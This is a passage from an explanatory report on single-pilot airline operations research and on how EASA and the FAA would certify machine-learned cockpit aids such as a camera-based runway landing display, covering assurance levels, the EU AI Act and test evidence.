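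One pilot also disconnected the autopilot by accident while dealing with the first hydraulic failure, and noticed only because this set off another alert. Three crews left the thrust reversers, which help to slow the aircraft after touchdown, out of their landing calculation. The result ruled out every nearby airport, so they flew about an hour further to London. Rutten and colleagues could not tell from their simulator study whether the omission was deliberate, but if it was a mistake, having two pilots did not prevent it.

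The final report by Rutten and colleagues concludes that nobody can currently demonstrate that the reduced-crew concept is as safe as normal operations. It identifies three main obstacles:

- **Incapacitation:** in an older simulator study, pilots took 90 seconds on average to detect that a colleague was subtly incapacitated. The researchers found no equipment that detects such problems as well as a colleague does.
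- **Sleep inertia:** a pilot who has just woken up may think less clearly for up to 35 minutes.
- **Cross-checking:** equipment could check some predictable tasks, but not every decision that a second pilot can question.

Fatigue made the first obstacle worse. In the other experiment, run in an A320 simulator, 80% of crews reported high fatigue while only one pilot was at the controls, and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep.

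According to the researchers, the hardest system failures to detect, with one pilot or two, are those that trigger no alert and produce wrong data within the normal range, such as a false position from manipulated GPS signals. A drifting runway cue is a failure of the same kind. Detecting such failures depends on the pilot's training, experience and alertness.

Some results were more favourable to reduced crews. Crews handled an engine fire equally well whether or not one pilot had just been called back from rest, though that pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire began. The researchers could not judge how well manufacturers' planned systems would work, because they lacked details of them. The study therefore shows that the evidence for equal safety is missing, but it does not rule out that future cockpits could be as safe. Because the study concentrates on the cruise, it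 does not measure how often pilots would catch a wrong runway cue during a landing, when both would normally be at the controls.

### How manufacturers and pilots see the study

Airbus and Dassault had promoted single-pilot operation during cruise to ease pilot shortages and give crews more rest on long flights, according to AVweb's *Proposal Launched For Single-Pilot Airline Ops During Cruise Flight Phase*. The lone pilot would have had to meet higher standards of experience and health. These could reduce some errors and illnesses, but they do not replace a cross-check. The final report also found that periodic medical examinations cannot predict more than half of all incapacitations.

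*Final Report on Stakeholder Engagement* (Ferraiuolo, 2025) lists Airbus, Dassault, Embraer and the pilot associations among the organisations consulted during the project. The manufacturers' strongest remaining argument is that the researchers could not evaluate the new systems. The manufacturers can strengthen it only by supplying the details and test results that the study lacked.

ECA welcomed the conclusion as confirmation of its long-standing concerns. Its technical director, Juan-Carlos Lozano, called the push for smaller crews commercially driven and said that new cockpit technology should complement two pilots, not replace them. A commercial motive does not show whether the concept is safe. The transport workers' federation, ITF, has since joined the pilots' campaign (*Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight*).

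EASA has paused its work on rules for reduced crews. AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops* reports that the agency will reconsider only after manufacturers have developed and thoroughly tested "smart cockpit" systems that manage workload, monitor the pilot's health and provide an automatic safety backup. Dubois, in *Single-Pilot Operations Run Out Of Steam In Europe*, expects that without regulatory support for smaller crews, projects on AI for landing and diversions, such as Airbus's DragonFly, may remain at the research stage for some years. DragonFly's landing guidance and taxi alerts could still be useful to a crew of two, but Airbus would have to justify their cost without the savings from a smaller crew.

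## What do European and American authorities require?

A camera-based landing aid needs the same kind of approval as any other installed equipment, whether the aircraft has one pilot or two. Europe has proposed rules for machine learning in aviation but has not adopted them, and the FAA plans to rely mainly on its existing rules. For now, both authorities settle the details project by project. The table shows how binding each kind of document is.

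| Document | Status in late 2026 | Effect on an applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Existing rules on aircraft systems, European and American | In force | Must comply |
| Special condition | Written for a particular design | Must comply if it covers the project |
| EASA certification review item or FAA issue paper | Written for a project | Records an open question and how to resolve it |
| Article 108 of the EU AI Act | In force | Indirect, through future aviation rules |
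| EASA's proposal NPA 2025-07 | Comments closed in March 2026 | None yet |
| EASA's 2024 concept paper | Guidance | Shows what EASA expects, and can become part of a project |
| Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper | Comments closed in August 2026 | None yet |
| FAA roadmap | Strategy | Explains the FAA's approach but sets no requirements |

### How the AI Act reaches the cockpit

The *EU AI Act*, a general law on artificial intelligence, sets requirements for "high-risk" systems in Chapter III, Section 2. They cover risk management, data, documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. These requirements will reach makers of cockpit equipment mostly through aviation rules. Article 108 amends the EU's main aviation law, the Basic Regulation, so that the European Commission must take the requirements into account when it adopts airworthiness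 rules on AI systems that are safety components.

The duty therefore falls on the Commission. EASA drafts the aviation rules, the Commission adopts those that must be law, and the manufacturer shows EASA that its product complies. The phrase "taken into account" also leaves some room for adaptation. For example, an aviation rule on record-keeping could require light aircraft to store only the images that triggered an alarm.

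An amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, extended this duty. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to ECIJA's *The European Parliament and the Council approve the Digital Omnibus Package* (2026). It adds the same paragraph to seven more articles of the Basic Regulation, including those on air operations (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*). The change is a technical correction and leaves EASA's certification system in place. It matters for landing aids because the rules on operations cover the procedures for using them.

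Under the same law, new AI requirements for machinery must apply by 2 August 2028. The aviation paragraphs require the Commission to consider the AI Act whenever it adopts the relevant aviation rules, but they set no deadline for it to adopt those rules.

### What EASA has proposed

EASA is responding to the AI Act with a rulemaking task, RMT.0742. *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, which sets out the task, divides it into four parts: a general framework, guidance on how to meet it, rule changes for the areas named in Article 108, and rule changes for other areas such as aerodromes. The work builds on the 2024 concept paper.

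The first result was Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, published on 10 November 2025. It contains general specifications for Level 1 and Level 2 systems and acceptable ways of meeting them. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reported a three-month comment period, but EASA later listed the closing date as 10 March 2026, four months after publication.

The proposal has three main subjects:

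- **AI assurance:** the applicant defines the operating conditions, shows that the training and test data represent them, and keeps the data sets independent. The network cannot learn in service. Developers have to retrain it on the ground and introduce the new version through a controlled change.
- **Human factors:** users must understand the system's limits and be able to intervene safely. This includes explanations that suit the task and the time available.
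- **Ethics:** the applicant considers effects such as the use of personal data, unfair bias and loss of skill. Waller's slides link these assessments to the AI Act's articles on risk management, data, transparency and human oversight.

EASA told Halldale that the amount of evidence an applicant needs depends on how much authority the system has and how much harm it could do. A system that steers to the runway would need more evidence than a landing display on both grounds, even if the two used the same network. EASA would also require organisations to measure performance in service and keep records that investigators can trace.

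A second proposal is meant to connect these general specifications to the rules under which EASA approves aircraft. For a landing aid, the important links are to initial airworthiness (which covers the equipment's design), air operations, and aircrew licensing and training. The second proposal was due in 2026, according to *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, an article on a website about drone rules. In September, Ryan reported that it had not yet been published and that the first was awaiting EASA's responses to comments.

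Until then, EASA works with its concept paper, which it describes as a first set of usable objectives rather than definitive guidance. EASA can still apply the paper to a project through a certification review item, a document that records an issue and EASA's position on it. According to its AI roadmap, EASA already applies the concept papers through special conditions, so an objective that starts as guidance can become a requirement for a particular aircraft.

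### Where the criticality limit falls

In its 2024 concept paper, EASA said it would not at first accept any machine-learned component containing items at assurance level A or B, which leaves level C as the highest level open to a trained network. EASA aims to gain experience where a mistake in the assurance method would do less harm.

The 2025 proposal is also limited in scope. EASA told Halldale that it was deliberately restricting the criticality of AI systems at first. *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies* reports that the draft excludes systems whose failure could be catastrophic. If this summary is accurate, the limit now depends on the severity of the failure instead of the assurance level.

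The two versions can lead to opposite results. On a large aeroplane, a network whose failure would be hazardous normally needs level B, so the 2024 limit excludes it but the draft might not. On a single-engine light aircraft, the FAA's guidance may require no more than level C for a primary system, even if its failure would be catastrophic. If EASA assigned the level in the same way, the 2024 limit would allow a network that steered such an aircraft, but the draft would not.

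| Use of the runway guidance | Severity | Likely level | 2024 limit | 2025 draft, as summarised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display in a single-engine light aircraft, good weather | Major | C | Allowed | Allowed |
| Display in a large aeroplane, as in EASA's cautious example | Hazardous | B | Excluded at first | Possibly allowed |
| Steering a single-engine light aircraft to touchdown | Catastrophic | C | Allowed on a literal reading | Excluded |
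| Steering an airliner to touchdown in fog | Catastrophic | A | Excluded at first | Excluded |

The third row shows why a limit based on severity makes more sense. The lower assurance level for light aircraft reflects their worse accident record, and a trained network is no easier to verify in those aircraft. The only detailed account of the draft limit here comes from a drone website, so a manufacturer should confirm it with EASA before choosing a design.

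It is less clear whether the proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper lifts the criticality limit. When EASA released it in June 2026, the agency announced guidance on Level 3 and on further techniques, such as reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, but did not mention lifting the limit. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* reports strict criticality limits for ready-made models such as large language models, which suggests that EASA has kept some restriction, but it does not say whether level B is still closed to other networks.

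The same blog post describes a new idea in Issue 03, "net safety benefit". If an AI system makes operations safer overall, an EASA board could lower its required assurance level by one step. The reduction would not apply to the most catastrophic failure conditions and could not take the level below a fixed minimum. A runway display on a large aeroplane might then move from level B to level C, while guidance that steers an airliner to the ground would stay at level A.

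Approval of the display would then depend on whether EASA applied its limit before or after the reduction. For now, it is safest for a manufacturer to plan on a limit of level C. The planned industry standard, ED-324/ARP6983, also goes no higher than level C.

### The American route: existing rules and issue papers

American regulations for aircraft equipment mostly specify the result a design must achieve. A system must perform its intended function, and the designer must reduce the risk from its failures to an acceptable level. The FAA applied these rules when software first entered aircraft. In its 2024 roadmap, it expects them to be adequate for neural networks whose weights stay fixed, but it considers the existing guidance on software and complex hardware inadequate for such networks. Applicants therefore have no standard method for showing that these networks meet the rules.

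An issue paper can fill that gap. The applicant proposes a method, the FAA raises objections, and the paper records the questions and the FAA's position until the questions are resolved. Collins's altitude function went through this process. If the regulations do not cover a new feature, the FAA can write a special condition, a binding requirement for that design. A network that kept learning in flight might need entirely new rules, because the version in use would no longer be the one the FAA had approved.

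In its roadmap, the FAA says it wants to proceed in steps, because it doubts that one kind of evidence will suit every AI system. It wants to start with less risky uses, such as experimental aircraft, small drones and functions whose failure would have only a minor effect. A landing display with a major failure condition is therefore a step beyond these first uses. The FAA intends to use industry standards as they become available. Its June 2026 assessment of AI assurance is a research report, so its recommendations do not bind applicants.

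The FAA would also treat most questions about pilots and AI as ordinary automation questions. If a pilot follows a wrong runway cue, the existing human factors rules apply whether the cue came from a neural network or a radio receiver. The FAA would look for AI-specific problems only where AI adds a new risk, such as a cue that fails in ways pilots cannot learn to recognise.

### What the two authorities agreed in June 2026

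At a conference in Virginia in June 2026, the FAA and EASA agreed to work on approving new aviation technology faster and to speed up the introduction of automated flight deck systems. *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals* (Ryan, 2026) reports that they also want to share more information on GPS interference, one of the main reasons for wanting a camera as a backup. Senior officials from both agencies will review progress regularly, and the next conference is in Cologne in June 2027.

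The commitments may help makers of AI systems, but the report on them does not mention machine learning, and "automated flight deck technologies" could equally mean conventional equipment such as Garmin Autoland. The authorities also did not announce a common test for trained networks, so the agreement does not yet reduce the evidence a manufacturer has to prepare.

A common approach would be useful because an approval from one authority does not automatically apply in the other's territory. The second authority normally validates the first one's approval and can rely on much of its work. If the two disagree about how to judge a neural network, the manufacturer may have to repeat tests or write two versions of the same argument. Daedalean and Avidyne tried to avoid this by having EASA review their traffic detector in parallel with the FAA.

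### What the maker of a landing aid would have to show

Suppose a small company wants to sell a camera-based landing aid for four-seat, single-engine aircraft. A trained neural network finds the runway, and ordinary software shows the pilot how far the aircraft is from the desired path. The aid works only in daylight and good visibility, is not connected to the autopilot, and switches off at 200 feet (60 metres). The network's weights do not change in flight.

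The table lists the main evidence for each authority. The European column draws on the questions EASA suggested to other regulators in September 2026. The American column combines the roadmap with the evidence the FAA has sought about finished models.

| Subject | EASA | FAA |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The task, the operating conditions, and what pilots must not use the aid for | That the aid performs its intended function in the stated conditions |
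| Risk | The AI level, the severity of each failure and the assurance level | The severity of each failure and the assurance level |
| Data | How the team chose, labelled and protected the images, and why they represent real approaches | The evidence agreed in the issue paper |
| Trained network | Accuracy on unseen images, robustness and stability across the operational design domain | Expected error, confidence in that figure, and sensitivity to small changes in the image |
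| Pilot | A realistic role in normal and abnormal conditions, with suitable alerts, explanations and training | Compliance with existing human factors rules |
| Ethics | An assessment of the relevant effects, such as loss of skill | Only effects on safety |
| Service | Detection of drift, misuse, cyber threats and unexpected behaviour | In-service monitoring, and new safety evidence for each retrained version |

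The company would first have to agree with each authority on how severe misleading guidance of this kind is. Balduzzi and colleagues rated it as major, but EASA assumed in its worked example that it could contribute to a hazardous failure. For a single-engine aircraft, the FAA's guidance can lead to level C in both cases, but the permitted failure rate would be one in 10,000 flight hours for a major failure and one in 100,000 for a hazardous one.

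If the company wanted to demonstrate the lower of these standards by testing alone, and each flight lasted an hour and ended with one approach, it would need

3 ÷ (1/10,000) = 30,000 approaches

without misleading guidance. Ten aircraft flying ten approaches a day would need 300 days. The authorities might accept less flying if the company had strong evidence from simulation and a runtime monitor, but it would have to agree on that combination before starting the tests. Otherwise it could spend a year collecting approaches at familiar airports, only for a reviewer to ask for unfamiliar ones.

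*Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) quotes an EASA objective that requires the company to check that the trained model is stable over its whole operational design domain. For the landing aid, a small change in brightness should not move the detected runway edge by several pixels, whether the runway is two miles away or close, dry or wet, in open country or next to a river. The company would have to explain how it chose the combinations of conditions it tested and why the gaps between them are safe.

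The FAA acknowledges in its roadmap that engineers may be unable to identify all of a network's abnormal behaviour. It suggests heavy stress testing of the network, followed by more tests of the complete system and the aircraft. The company should therefore test what happens when glare, a dirty lens and a wrong runway width occur together, as well as what the network does with each image.

The ethics assessment is the clearest difference between the two columns. The FAA's roadmap leaves ethics out unless safety is involved, as in its example of a health monitor that works better for pilots of some ethnicities than others. A landing aid that looks only at runways raises few such questions. Loss of pilot skill would probably matter to both authorities, because it affects safety.

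Connecting the aid to the autopilot a year later would mean revisiting much of this work. Even if the network stayed the same, EASA would probably raise the system to Level 2, and both authorities would reassess how severe a failure would be. If the aid steered all the way to touchdown, the draft European limit could exclude it. A company that expects to connect the aid to the autopilot should record enough data from the start to support the stricter case.

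### Are the requirements too slow, too vague or too lenient?

The complaint about speed is based partly on EASA's own forecasts. Dubois reported that EASA thought the first Level 1 certification was possible in 2025, but it does not seem to have happened yet. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects no approvals at Level 2 or 3A before 2035, or at Level 3B before 2050. On that timetable, Boeing's automatic taxiing system would wait about nine years for approval, although a working prototype exists.

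EASA can argue that companies don't have to wait for the general rules, because special conditions already allow them to apply. The FAA argues that it needs experience from real projects before it can write sensible criteria. Both arguments are reasonable, and an applicant can be late even when the authorities have told it how they will proceed, as PilotEye's unfinished audits show. But the FAA also acknowledges that uncertainty about acceptable methods makes it harder to bring products to market. A small company may not be able to afford to spend years negotiating a method that a competitor could then follow more cheaply.

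Researchers who have tried to apply EASA's guidance say it is vague. Werner and colleagues found that it sets objectives without specifying the tools and methods for meeting them, particularly for turning an aircraft's operating conditions into requirements for a network. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) points out that EASA wants evidence that verification leaves no safety gaps in the operational design domain, but that this becomes very difficult to prove as the number of conditions grows.

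Authorities leave some requirements vague on purpose. A rule that demanded a million test images would be easy to check, but a company could meet it with a million nearly identical pictures of one runway. Broad objectives let the authority reject such evidence and let the applicant propose something better. However, two applicants with similar products may face different demands, and because authorities usually keep project documents confidential, the second may not know what the first had to show. Publishing worked examples that include accepted evidence, with commercial details removed, would help without forcing applicants to use a single method.

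The European Cockpit Association is more worried about leniency. It objects to giving AI any operational authority, and told Halldale that the "AI" label should not justify less control or understanding than other equipment requires. EASA answers that AI cannot lower safety expectations, and points to the limits on criticality and on learning in service. These limits are real safeguards, but they do not fully answer the pilots' objections. Level 2B would still let software make some decisions on its own, and limits on criticality do not settle who should have authority.

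A net safety benefit could justify a lower assurance level, but it is hard to show from accident records alone. It is fair to count the accidents that a landing aid prevents, since rejecting a useful aid would let those accidents happen. But if the aid would prevent 20 accidents per million approaches, the company would need about 150,000 approaches without an accident caused by the aid to show from those records that it causes fewer than 20 per million. The company would need this evidence before it could justify the lower assurance level, when it has the least experience with the aid in service.

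Issue 03 would let companies gather data through "shadow operations", in which a system runs on real flights without influencing them. This would be a good way to count misleading outputs before pilots depend on the aid. The data could not show how many of those outputs pilots would follow, so the company would still need simulator trials to estimate how many accidents the aid might cause.
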